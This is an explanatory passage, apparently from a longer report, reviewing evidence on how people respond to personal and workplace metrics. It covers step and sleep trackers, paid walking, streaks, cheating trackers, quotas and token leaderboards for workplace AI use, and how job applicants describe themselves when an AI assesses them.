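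A commitment device is useful because it stops a tired person from renegotiating her target at nine in the evening, but she also needs the freedom to renegotiate so that the target stays subordinate to her health. She can partly resolve this conflict by setting a review date in advance, so that she keeps to the target tonight and reconsiders it in March. Yet Nguyen has heard from many people who put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten the larger goal. These reports are informal, but they suggest that having endorsed a target at the start is weak evidence that a person controls it now. Stronger evidence would be that she still reviews the target and has sometimes changed it as a result.

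### When people's own judgment is unreliable

A crude number can also correct a flattering belief. A man who thinks of himself as active may discover that he takes 2,500 steps on a normal working day. Nguyen's way of adjusting goals depends on how life feels, and people can misread their feelings or interpret them in whatever way is most comfortable. A strict coach might say Nguyen's switch from difficult climbs to elegant ones was an excuse to stop improving.

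Nguyen's account allows for part of this objection, because using a number as information does not count as value capture. The man can learn from his 2,500 steps and then think about his health more broadly, without making steps his aim. The number is also most informative before he starts to chase it, by Goodhart's law. Still, the objection limits the argument for fitting goals to oneself. Doing so works only for people who interpret their own experience reasonably well, and others may be better off with an outside standard.

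### Self-trackers who question their data

Regular contact with numbers may not be enough to replace people's goals, judging by the Quantified Self, a community of people who track aspects of their own lives and have met to discuss it since 2008. In *From data fetishism to quantifying selves*, an ethnographic study of its members, Sharon and Zandbergen (2016) found that some used tracking as a form of mindfulness, to resist social norms, or to help them communicate and tell stories about their lives. They argue against the common view that self-trackers are drawn to numbers mainly because numbers seem true and objective.

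This is good evidence that people can live with a lot of personal data and keep interpreting it for themselves. It is consistent with Nguyen's claim that a Fitbit invites value capture but does not force it. It is also compatible with application capture, since a member could sincerely describe tracking as mindfulness and still use the count to decide whether to go out to dinner.

Members of the community are also unusual. They often design their own projects and change what they record as their interests shift, much as participants with flexible measures could in the 2023 surrogation experiment. An essay on the Quantified Self website describes how the group has shifted its focus from tracking tools toward reflecting on the practice of tracking. Most people who check a sleep score have no group of fellow enthusiasts asking them what they think it means.

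## What happens when people track their own bodies and habits?

Quantified Self members design their own projects and discuss them with others, so they are a poor guide to how tracking affects someone who only wears a watch. Experiments are more informative. Researchers have shown people a count of their own activity, hidden it, falsified it, or paid people based on it, and then looked at what else changed.

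### Counting shapes, steps and pages

Jordan Etkin, a marketing professor at Duke University, tested how measuring a pleasant activity affects how much of it people do and how much they enjoy it. Her 2016 paper reports six experiments, which Duke's Fuqua School of Business describes in *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*. In one, 105 students colored simple shapes for 10 minutes. Students who heard how many shapes they had finished completed more of them, but they enjoyed the coloring less and showed less creativity, which the count didn't measure.

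Etkin then asked 95 students to record their thoughts during a day of walking. She offered some of them a pedometer, which all but four accepted, and told them to check their steps regularly. The rest wore a pedometer with its display taped over and believed they were testing its comfort. The students who could see their steps walked farther but enjoyed it less, even though they had chosen to wear the device.

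In a version of the study with 100 participants, some could choose whether to look at their step counts, and 71 percent later reported checking regularly. Again, people who could see their steps walked more and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

The other three experiments used reading. Among 310 people who read for eight minutes, a running page count made reading less enjoyable and more like work, unless Etkin had told them beforehand that the reading was useful and educational. She concludes that a count draws attention to output, which does little harm when people already think of the activity as work. Distraction alone doesn't explain the effect, because people who had to keep an eight-digit number in mind while reading read less text but didn't enjoy it any less.

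Etkin also studied what people did once the counting stopped. In one experiment, 236 people read for eight minutes, then for two more with no page count. Those who had seen a count during the first eight minutes read less in the final two than those who hadn't. In the last experiment, half of 66 readers could check their progress by moving the cursor to a corner of the screen. They read more pages in eight minutes than the other half, but were less likely to keep reading when Etkin gave them the choice.

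The economists' models of pay predict that people will return to their old habits when a reward ends. Etkin's readers fell below theirs, perhaps because the count had partly replaced enjoyment as their reason to read. But they had also read more by then, so they may have been tired or felt they had done enough. The extra output is easier to interpret because no prize depended on the count. Just seeing a number can lead people to put in more effort. In the 10-hour example, this would be a weight w above zero without any payment.

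Tracking may work differently when a task is harder than coloring or strolling. In *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, Jin, Halvari and colleagues ran three experiments with more demanding tasks, such as six minutes of solving riddles. Tracking increased women's enjoyment more than men's, apparently because it raised women's sense of competence more. The benefit was smaller among women whom the researchers had prompted to overestimate their abilities.

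Etkin's tasks also mattered little to the people doing them. Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, found that people prefer to quantify behaviors they consider important and controllable. Someone training for a marathon has reasons to keep running that a student with a coloring sheet lacks, so counting may weaken the runner's motivation less.

### False step counts

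A number can also change what people believe about themselves. *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (Zahrt, Evans and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which 162 adults wore an Apple Watch for five weeks. The watch showed no step count in the first week. After that, one group saw their true count, a second saw a count 40 percent too low, and a third saw a count 40 percent too high. A fourth group saw true counts and also watched videos about how beliefs about exercise can affect health. The researchers excluded the few people who worked out that their count was false.

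The false counts did not change how much people walked. A person who took 7,000 steps and saw 4,200 walked about as far as before. This counts against the idea that people treat any visible number as a target, because people chasing the count should have walked more to make up the shortfall. The result also differs from Etkin's, although her pedometer studies lasted only a day. People may work toward a count while it is new and then lose interest in it.

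The low step counts did affect how people judged themselves. On a seven-point scale of how adequate and healthy they considered their activity, people shown true counts rose by 0.29 points and people shown deflated counts fell by 0.16. The deflated group also ate more fatty food and less fresh produce than the true-count group, and reported lower self-esteem and worse mental health. Inflated counts made little difference. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that 9,800 steps may seem much like 7,000, while 4,200 looks low.

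These results need caution because Zahrt and colleagues call the study exploratory and tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The gap in mental health came mostly from the true-count group improving, since the deflated group's average fell by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. Resting heart rate rose by 3.9 beats a minute in the deflated group and by 3.6 among people with flattering counts, so discouraging numbers may not explain the rise.

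The trial mainly shows that people believe their trackers, and it would be a stretch to call this surrogation. A watch usually counts steps better than memory does, and walking is good for health, so a person who sees a low count has some reason to think she is doing too little. But what people conclude from the number can change. The videos came with tasks that asked people to notice housework and other effort they might not think of as exercise, and this group's rating of its own activity rose by 0.61, about twice as much as with true counts alone. An AI health coach, which comments on the numbers it displays, could presumably influence such ratings too.

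### Sleep scores and anxiety

People can raise their step count by going for a walk, but they can't sleep more simply by trying harder, and worrying about sleep may keep them awake. Clinicians use the word "orthosomnia" for an anxious, perfectionist pursuit of good sleep data. The term comes from a 2017 article by Kelly Baron and colleagues, which described three patients. Case reports like these show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is, or whether trackers cause the anxiety or anxious sleepers buy trackers.

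Some devices compare a user's sleep with that of the general population. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, the protocol for a randomized trial, suggests that this comparison might prolong sleep-related anxiety. Trials provide little evidence on this hypothesis.

*Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022) randomly gave 54 healthy sleepers a good or a poor sleep score and told them it reflected their usual sleep. The poor score did not make their minds more active before bed or change how well they thought they slept. But this was a small pilot study, and a single bad score may bother healthy sleepers much less than a bad score every morning bothers someone with insomnia.

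Even a clear case of orthosomnia does not necessarily mean that the score has replaced good sleep as the person's goal. A man who lies awake worrying about his score may still want only a good night's sleep, and have chosen a bad way to get it. It would be stronger evidence of goal replacement if he woke up rested, saw a low score and changed his habits to raise it.

Research on athletes is also hard to interpret. *The double-edged sword of self-tracking*, a 2024 study of cyclists and triathletes, lists problems that earlier researchers had reported, including less enjoyment of movement, weaker body awareness and a feeling of being controlled by numbers. Yet *Association between the use of fitness trackers, perfectionism, motivation and anxiety* (2026) found no consistent difference in worry between athletes with and without trackers, and those without them had more trouble concentrating.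 Because the athletes chose whether to use a tracker, the comparison can't separate the tracker's effects from differences that already existed between the groups.

### Paying people to walk

*Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein, Haaland et al., 2016) reports on TRIPPA, a large trial of tracking with rewards. The researchers randomly assigned 800 employees in Singapore, most of them with desk jobs, to four groups. One group received no tracker, another received a Fitbit, and the other two received a Fitbit and could earn 15 Singapore dollars for a week of at least 50,000 steps, or 30 for at least 70,000. One of these last two groups kept the money, and the other gave it to charity.

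The payments lasted six months, and the researchers followed everyone for another six. They judged the results with a sealed motion sensor instead of the Fitbits. Participants wore it for a week at the start, at six months and at 12 months. They could not read it or earn money from it, so it served as a held-out measure. The main outcome was moderate-to-vigorous activity in stretches of at least 10 minutes.

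| Group | Extra minutes a week at 6 months, compared with no tracker | Extra minutes a week at 12 months, compared with no tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit only | 16 (could be chance) | 37 |
| Fitbit and charity payments | 21 | 32 |
| Fitbit and cash | 29 | 15 (could be chance) |

Paying people for steps clearly made them walk more. At six months, the cash group took about 700 more steps a day than the Fitbit-only group, according to the sealed sensor. But it did only 13 more minutes of brisk activity a week, a difference that could be due to chance. No group improved in weight, blood pressure, fitness or quality of life at either date. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that paying for minutes of brisk activity directly might have been better.

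After the payments ended, the cash group did 23 fewer minutes of brisk activity a week than the Fitbit-only group. The researchers call this a potential undermining effect, meaning that the money may have weakened people's own motivation. The evidence for this is mixed. The cash group had only returned to roughly its starting level, and the difference arose because the Fitbit-only group had become slightly more active. The cash group also still took about 500 more steps a day than people who never had a tracker.

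Few participants seem to have come to care about their step count for its own sake. At six months, 88 percent of the cash group still wore the Fitbit, compared with 62 percent of the other two Fitbit groups. By month 12, about 10 percent of each group still wore it. Some may have switched to another device, but people who cared about the count itself would probably have kept checking it.

Comparing the two devices also gives a rough check for gaming. In the cash group, the Fitbits recorded an average of 11,010 steps on the days people wore them, while the sealed sensors recorded about 8,900 at six months. In the Fitbit-only group, the figures were 8,550 and about 7,900. The gap was about 2,100 steps with cash and 700 without. Cheating could produce this pattern, although participants had to sign an oath that the steps were their own. It could also have arisen without cheating, because the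 sealed sensor covered only one week and people who earned money from the Fitbit had a good reason to wear it from morning to night.

People who walk more for money might compensate by sitting more the rest of the day. Sloan, Kim and colleagues (2018) checked this with the TRIPPA data in *The influence of a consumer-wearable activity tracker on sedentary time* and found no difference between the groups. The cash group spent about 71 percent of its waking hours sedentary both before and during the payments. People in this group had reported sitting less in the original trial, but data from the sealed sensor did not confirm it.

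Other trials give little evidence that rewards generally leave people worse off. In *Financial incentives for physical activity in adults* (2025), Salmani, Prapavessis and colleagues combined 15 trials and found that payments added 1,128 steps a day while they lasted. In the five trials that kept measuring steps afterwards, people who had received payments still walked 573 more steps a day than the comparison groups, though the average follow-up was only about nine weeks. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013) reviews trials in which people who had earned money for quitting smoking or losing weight did no worse than others once the money stopped.

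These findings are compatible with Etkin's. Hardly anyone quits smoking for enjoyment, so a reward has little enjoyment to reduce. However, the gains often fade. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* (2025) reports that 3,835 people who had made little use of a fitness program became more active during a week of double points, but half of them had relapsed within three weeks.

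### Targets and streaks

Rewards also affect when people stop walking. Singapore's National Steps Challenge gave participants points toward shopping vouchers when they reached 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 steps in a day. *Hourly step recommendations to achieve daily goals for working and older adults* (Ang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 52,346 daily totals from 3,075 participants. Only 1,090 totals were between 9,500 and 9,999 steps, while 7,507 were between 10,000 and 10,499. There were smaller jumps at 5,000 and 7,500.

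This is bunching, an unusual cluster of results at or just above a target. The peak at 10,000 formed between 8 p.m. and midnight, so many people probably checked their total in the evening and did enough more to reach the target. Ang and colleagues also found that the number of days dropped above each target, which may mean that people lost motivation once they had earned their points. They had no comparison group without rewards, but it is hard to think of another reason so many days would end just past a round number.

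Bunching is not necessarily bad, because a person who stops at 10,100 steps may have done more than she would have without a target. We can't tell from the totals whether she walked or just shook her phone, or what she would otherwise have done that evening. Later seasons of the challenge encouraged 150 minutes of moderate activity a week instead of 10,000 steps a day.

A streak is the number of days in a row on which someone has done something. In experiments published in 2023, Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were more likely to repeat a behavior when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same things. The effect was weaker when people could "repair" a broken streak. Silverman and Barasch conclude that people treat keeping a streak going as a goal in itself.

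Giving up exercise after breaking a streak comes closer to goal replacement than most of what the evidence on step counts shows. Missing one day of exercise in 60 hardly affects anyone's fitness, but it resets the streak to zero. Someone who then quits is responding to the record, since the benefits of exercising tomorrow are the same as before. But a streak can also work as a commitment device. A runner may know that the number means nothing and still use it to make herself run in the rain.

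### Cheating the tracker

Journalists have reported people attaching fitness trackers to pets and power tools to collect steps. These stories are good evidence that some people game their trackers, but we can't tell from them how common it is. Some of these people were probably joking or curious about the device, while others wanted to win a contest at work or earn a reward.

In an experiment published in 2015, Sohrab Saeb and colleagues asked 14 people to fool a smartphone program that classified their activity, for example by shaking the phone while sitting so that the program would register walking. Whenever someone succeeded, the researchers retrained the program on the deceptive movements and asked the person to try again. Some people never fooled it, while others kept finding new tricks through five rounds of retraining.

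In an experiment by Saeb and colleagues, an activity-tracking program trained only on normal movement identified the true activity about 38 percent of the time when people were trying to deceive it. Training on deceptive movements raised this to about 84 percent, and examples from one person helped the program detect deception by others. This supports the idea that a better sensor can reduce gaming. But the researchers told participants to cheat, so the experiment measures how well people can fool a tracker when they try, not how many would try without being asked.

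### Do trackers make people more active?

People who track their steps probably do walk more on average, at least for a while. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a 2007 review in which people with pedometers increased their activity by 26.9 percent. But most of the studies in that review measured the increase with the pedometer itself, so a person who wore it for 14 hours instead of 10 would appear to have walked more. Weight loss in these studies also did not depend on how many steps people had added. The sealed sensor in the TRIPPA trial avoids part of the measurement problem, and it recorded modest benefits.

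Later reviews had mixed results, according to Zahrt and colleagues. Some found that trackers increased activity or reduced weight. Others found no benefit, or harm, when they compared trackers with another health program instead of with no program.

People can gain on average even while diverting some effort, as in the 10-hour example. A study that measures only steps would miss whatever people gave up to walk more.

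### Which studies can detect which problem

Gaming, effort diversion and goal replacement leave different traces, and most of these studies could pick up only one or two of them.

| Study | Gaming | Effort diversion | Goal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etkin | Not tested | Yes, in coloring: more shapes, less creativity | Suggestive: people worked for a count that earned them nothing |
| Zahrt and colleagues | Not tested | No clear sign | Some evidence against: low counts did not make people walk more |
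| Robson and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested: the study measured arousal and perceived sleep |
| TRIPPA | Possible, from the gap between the two devices | Weak sign: cash raised steps more clearly than brisk activity | Evidence against for most people, who stopped wearing the Fitbit |
| Ang and colleagues | Can't separate it from honest walking | Can't show it without a second measure | Can't separate it from wanting vouchers |
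| Silverman and Barasch | Not tested | Not tested | The closest evidence: people valued the streak itself |
| Saeb and colleagues | Possible when people are told to cheat | Not tested | Not tested |

Goal replacement is the hardest to detect with these designs. While a reward is on offer, people who want the number behave like people who want the voucher. If researchers then remove the number, nobody can pursue it, even those who have come to care about it. Etkin's experiments and the research on streaks used no vouchers, but neither made people choose between the number and something they valued more. Nguyen's relative's friends faced that choice when they skipped the opera.

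## How do workers respond to dashboards that score them?

A score at work is harder to ignore than a step counter at home. In 2025 and 2026, many companies began tracking how much each employee used AI, and some set minimum targets or ranked staff. Like step totals, these figures are counts, not judgments by an AI model.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence comes from a large Chinese medical-device company that Gong and colleagues call MedTech Corp. In March 2025 it gave its non-production staff an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. But by the end of the month only 14.8 percent of the staff had tried it.

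The chief executive's office then ordered about 5,000 employees to each send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and anyone who missed it again would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. The assistant showed employees a running count of their queries that month, but not the target.

The share of employees who had tried the assistant rose to 46 percent by the end of April and 59 percent by the end of June. The order applied to every branch at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many would have started anyway, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a sudden jump. The figures may also include employees who tried the assistant but did not make it part of their work.

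Many users did what the quota required and little more. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries, and 95 percent sent no more than 220. The spike at exactly 200 is better evidence that people were aiming for the target, because the 95 percent includes people who fell far short of it. Use also rose late in the month, from about 3 percent of the month's queries on each workday in the first half to 7 to 8 percent on each of the last few workdays.

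Gong and colleagues could also see what employees had asked. They counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had sent earlier that month, or if a language model classified it as personal or off-task. The model's labels agreed well with human readers' labels on a test sample of 1,000 queries. Under the 200-query target, 31 percent of queries were low quality.

Some of these queries were probably innocent, since people repeat questions in the hope of a better answer. But the repetition was concentrated near the monthly deadline, which suggests much of it was gaming. The query-quality labels did not exist until 2026, so query quality is a useful held-out measure.

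### What disappeared when the quota fell

After three months, branches reported that employees found 200 queries a month too time-consuming. Headquarters cut the target to 100 without looking at what employees had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as a new rule while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to 100 queries in July and eight more switched later in the year. The other 15 still enforced the old quota in December.

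Because of this confusion, employees of the same company worked under different targets in the same month. Gong and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose average use falls from 100 queries to 60 in a branch that switches to the lower target, and from 100 to 90 in branches that don't. The branch that switched would probably have lost 10 of those 40 queries anyway, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a drop of 30.

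The method assumes that all the branches would have followed the same trend if none had switched. Nobody can observe that directly, but the evidence supports it. Branches that switched had similar staff and earlier AI use to those that never did, and the two groups followed similar trends before the change. Employees in branches that kept the old quota also continued to cluster near 200.

| Outcome per employee per month | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
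|---|---|---|
| All queries | −29 (a 30% fall) | −43 to −17 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26 | −33 to −19 |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | −3 (could be chance) | −14 to +7 |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% | +1% to +15% |

Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the decline. Their share of all queries fell from 31 percent under the higher target to 18 percent under the lower one. The spike moved to the new target of 100 queries, which 11 percent of users hit exactly, but more people now continued past the target. A quarter sent more than 110 queries, compared with 5 percent who sent more than 220 under the old target.

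The small change in work-related queries is an average of two opposite changes. People who had been close to 200 in at least one earlier month sent about 20 fewer work-related queries and 39 fewer repeated or off-task ones. The higher quota may have kept these people doing some useful activity, or they may have padded their totals with queries that only looked like work. Everyone else sent about 14 more work-related queries and 13 fewer repeated or off-task ones, so their total hardly changed.

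The rise in sales is the most surprising result. It is based on more than 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the true effect could be as small as 1 percent. Gong and colleagues can't say what caused it. Under the multitask model of pay, a quota takes effort away from selling, but 30 queries probably take only an hour or two a month, which seems too little to explain a 7 percent rise. The rush to fill the quota at the end of the month may have hurt sales more if it came just as salespeople were trying to close deals.

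### The token leaderboards of 2026

Software companies more often count tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process, which OpenAI estimates at about four characters each. An AI agent that works for hours can use enormous numbers of them. By early 2026, people in the industry were using the word "tokenmaxxing" for deliberately running up high totals.

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built Claudeonomics, a ranking of coworkers by how many AI tokens they used, named after Anthropic's Claude models. It tracked more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees kept AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.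 The ranking disappeared two days after the report. Meta said the employee had decided to take it down without being asked by the company.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely of *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work. One suspected that Meta wanted the extra activity so that it could train its next coding model on the records. If that guess is right, some of the waste was useful to Meta, and it is less clear whether employees were gaming the company or the other way round.

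Microsoft had run its own token leaderboard since January. A fairly new engineer there told Gergely that they asked the AI questions the documentation already answered, and had it build features only to throw them away. The engineer was afraid of standing out for using too little AI, and didn't care about reaching the top of the ranking. At Salesforce, a small program on employees' computers showed their AI spending next to a minimum, which totaled $170 a month for two coding tools. Staff could look up any colleague's spending, and many reportedly aimed for slightly above the average.

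In May, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb an internal ranking called KiroRank. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers watched it anyway. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

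Amazon closed KiroRank on May 29. A spokesperson called it an informal tracker that a group of employees created and said it was never meant to promote AI use for its own sake, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. The official announcement said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost.

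Nearly everything known about gaming at these companies comes from press reports and anonymous staff, and several of the articles repeat the same reporting. They are good evidence that some employees inflated their totals, but they don't show whether one engineer in 50 did it or one in three, which is why the Chinese query logs are so valuable.

### From ranking people to asking them questions

Shopify had a token leaderboard in 2025, before any of these companies did. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, said at the time that the company celebrated the people at the top if they were doing great work with AI. He later told Gergely that Shopify had renamed it a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people to compete for first place.

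Shopify still shows each person's spending on internal profiles, but Thawar uses the figures to ask the biggest spenders what they are building. If someone's spending jumps within a day, the company can cut off their access until they confirm the spending was intentional, which also catches runaway AI agents. An engineer who had wasted tokens would have an awkward conversation with Thawar, so there is less incentive to do it. The approach seems sensible, though the evidence that it works comes mainly from Thawar, who is in charge of it.

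By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T had shifted from encouraging employees' AI use to capping it, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Meta later told its engineers that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact.

Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers on October 27. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the company's engineering leaders call token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. They would prefer to measure long-term outcomes, but these take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Under the guidance, an engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should explain why to colleagues and a manager. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the guidance calls such a result "a finding, not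 a failing".

But Amazon still tracks AI usage. The same guidance says that usage metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter". It encourages managers to compare the lightest and heaviest AI users on their teams, to find out why some people use it so little and whether the others are producing more. These questions are reasonable, but an engineer who doesn't want to be asked about low usage still has a reason to use AI when the work doesn't need it.

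### The case for counting AI use

The best argument for a usage metric is that people often won't try a new tool without a push. Conaway (2026) makes this case in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research program that studies software teams. About 30 percent of developers in a DORA survey had little or no trust in AI output. A ranking gives hesitant developers a fairly low-stakes reason to experiment. The figures can also help identify heavy users who have found good methods and could teach their colleagues.

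Conaway still concludes that the drawbacks are larger. Token counts are easy to game and expensive to raise, and rankings can make people fear for their jobs. Some developers reportedly keep their best prompts to themselves to beat their colleagues. Conaway suggests counting use by team, application or type of task instead of by person. However, much of the evidence for these harms, like the stories about Meta and Amazon, comes from press reports and anecdotes.

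The Chinese quota offers some support to both sides. First-time use rose sharply just after the quota began, with 31 percent of employees first using the assistant in April, 9 percent in May and about 4 percent in June. By June, few people were using it for the first time, but employees still had to make 200 queries a month. This pattern supports a short or modest push more than a demanding permanent quota. It doesn't show whether the new users would have continued without a quota, because the company never tried that.

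Even when nobody games them, token counts are a poor measure of how much someone gets done. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers for five weeks at JetBrains, a software company that had set no spending target. They compared each engineer's token use with their commits, which are changes saved to a shared body of code. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 percent more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those with heavy AI use involved at least 39 times as many tokens as those with light use.

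Some of the extra tokens may have gone to useful work that never becomes a commit. In a company survey, technical staff often said they used the same AI agents for research, data analysis and planning. Agarwal and colleagues could not separate such work from waste, and neither could a manager who sees only the total. Amazon's claim of a good correlation may still be true, since a correlation can hold across a large company but be far too weak to use for judging one engineer.

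A company can instead set a target for output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that each engineer should double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged. The obvious way to game this target is to split one change into several small ones.

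The company nearly reached its goal after ten months, and the extra pull requests were larger than before. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues attribute most of it to the growing use of AI tools, because output had barely changed when the target was announced. But each reviewer now had about twice as many pull requests to check, and more of the human reviews were approvals without comment. The company's headline number reflected the faster coding but not this extra load on reviewers. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat, so the thinner reviews had not caused visible harm.

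### Who games a workplace score?

Workers differ in how readily they cheat on the measures that determine their pay. In an experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied call-center workers who raised donations by telephone and earned more when they reported more successes. The callers could claim pledges that nobody had made, so the company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. The researchers varied how many false claims the company appeared to catch. A significant fraction of callers cheated more when the risk of being caught seemed lower, but a substantial proportion did not change their behavior. Whether callers responded to the risk was related to how well they thought their employer treated them.

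Employees also fake cruder signs of work than donations. In 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth-management business over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear busy, Bloomberg reported, citing regulatory filings. It isn't clear from the reports whether they had neglected their work or had finished it and wanted to look occupied, but neither explanation suggests that they had come to value typing for its own sake.

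The same is true of most of the people who inflated their AI use. The Microsoft engineer knew that the discarded features were worthless and built them to protect a job. This kind of gaming should stop when the threat does. The Chinese company tested part of this prediction when it halved its quota, and the number of repeated or off-task queries fell immediately. But a smaller cluster of employees still made about 200 queries after their target dropped to 100. They may have grown attached to the old number, but habit could explain this just as well.

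Surrogation, or mistaking a measure for the goal it represents, seems likelier among the people who set targets than among those who game them, as with Wells Fargo's earlier targets for accounts per customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. But Nvidia sells the chips that process the tokens, so he may have a commercial reason for wanting people to use more.

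One Amazon worker's account hints at goal replacement among employees. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes the worker, who began to inflate their ranking after a critical performance review, as saying that finding ways to push the number higher was "the most fun I've had at work". The worker started because of pressure and seems to have ended up enjoying the score as a game, though they did not mistake a higher score for good work. A single anonymous quotation can't show whether the enthusiasm would have outlasted the ranking.

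The removal of a score from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is more informative because no employer had set a target. Users' public profiles displayed their streaks of daily contributions until GitHub removed the counters without warning in 2016. A 2021 study by Lukas Moldon and colleagues found that long streaks then became less common and people did less at weekends. Days with a single contribution also became rarer, which suggests that some programmers had been making one small change a day just to keep a streak going.

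Some developers who had publicly set out to contribute for 100 days in a row gave up after the site removed its streak counter. They could still have counted the days themselves, so the streak apparently mattered less to them once the site stopped displaying it. While the counter was visible, it had changed how these programmers spent their weekends without pressure from a manager or the threat of a fine.

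## Do people behave differently when an AI does the judging?

Some employers also use AI models to grade the quality of people's work, whereas token counts and contribution streaks measure only quantity. Co-op Legal Services in the UK uses an OpenAI-powered system to grade staff phone calls on more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026).

People adjust their behavior for human judges too. To find out whether they behave differently for an AI judge, researchers have to keep the task and reward the same and change only who people think will judge them.

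### Describing oneself to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, most of them about applying for a job or a college place. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI, rather than a person, to assess them. Goergen and colleagues call this "the AI assessment effect".

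In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Participants weren't told what the task was, so it gave them no reason to prefer one approach over another. On a seven-point scale, people who expected an AI rated their approach at 6.00 for analytical thinking and 4.20 for intuitive thinking. Those who expected a person rated theirs at 5.59 and 4.82.

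Answers about an imaginary college had no real consequences, so a later study offered a real prize. To win a place in a research pool, 1,789 online workers ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26. A lower total means that people described themselves as more analytical, and 18 is an even balance. The median was 16 among people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 among those who expected a person. The difference was small, but it appeared again in three more experiments with the same task.

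The evidence from a real job market is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. Among the 278 applicants, those assessed by AI rated themselves slightly more analytical (4.41 versus 4.02). But the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, and they asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which probably encouraged them to adapt their answers.

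Any judge might affect how people describe themselves, so another study included a third group who described themselves with no mention of assessment. Among 1,138 people, the average rating for analytical thinking was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. The increase over the baseline was more than twice as large with an AI as with a human. The baseline isn't necessarily accurate, since people can flatter themselves in any survey, but most of the increase under AI assessment was beyond what a human assessor produced.

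Such a shift could change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only candidates who rated themselves above 6 for analytical thinking, 27 percent of participants would pass under AI assessment but fail under human assessment. Few employers would hire on a self-rating alone, and some of these participants might have landed on different sides of the cutoff anyway because people's answers vary from day to day. Still, an average shift of about half a point can matter a great deal to people near a cutoff. In a later article for managers, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, the researchers also raise the concern that candidates may become harder to tell apart if they all stress the same traits.

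Many employers use AI for the first round and leave the final decision to a person. When Goergen and colleagues described this arrangement to participants, the effect was smaller but didn't disappear. The median total was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a person alone.

### Guessing what the machine wants

Goergen and colleagues think people emphasize analytical traits because they believe AI values them. In the college study, participants rated how much the assessor would favor analytical attributes over intuitive ones, averaging 5.79 for an AI assessor and 4.19 for a human one. People who held this belief more strongly also described themselves as more analytical, but that is only a correlation.

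Two further experiments changed the belief directly. In one, some participants first wrote down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and then presented themselves much as people did for a human judge. In the other, participants who wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human judge.

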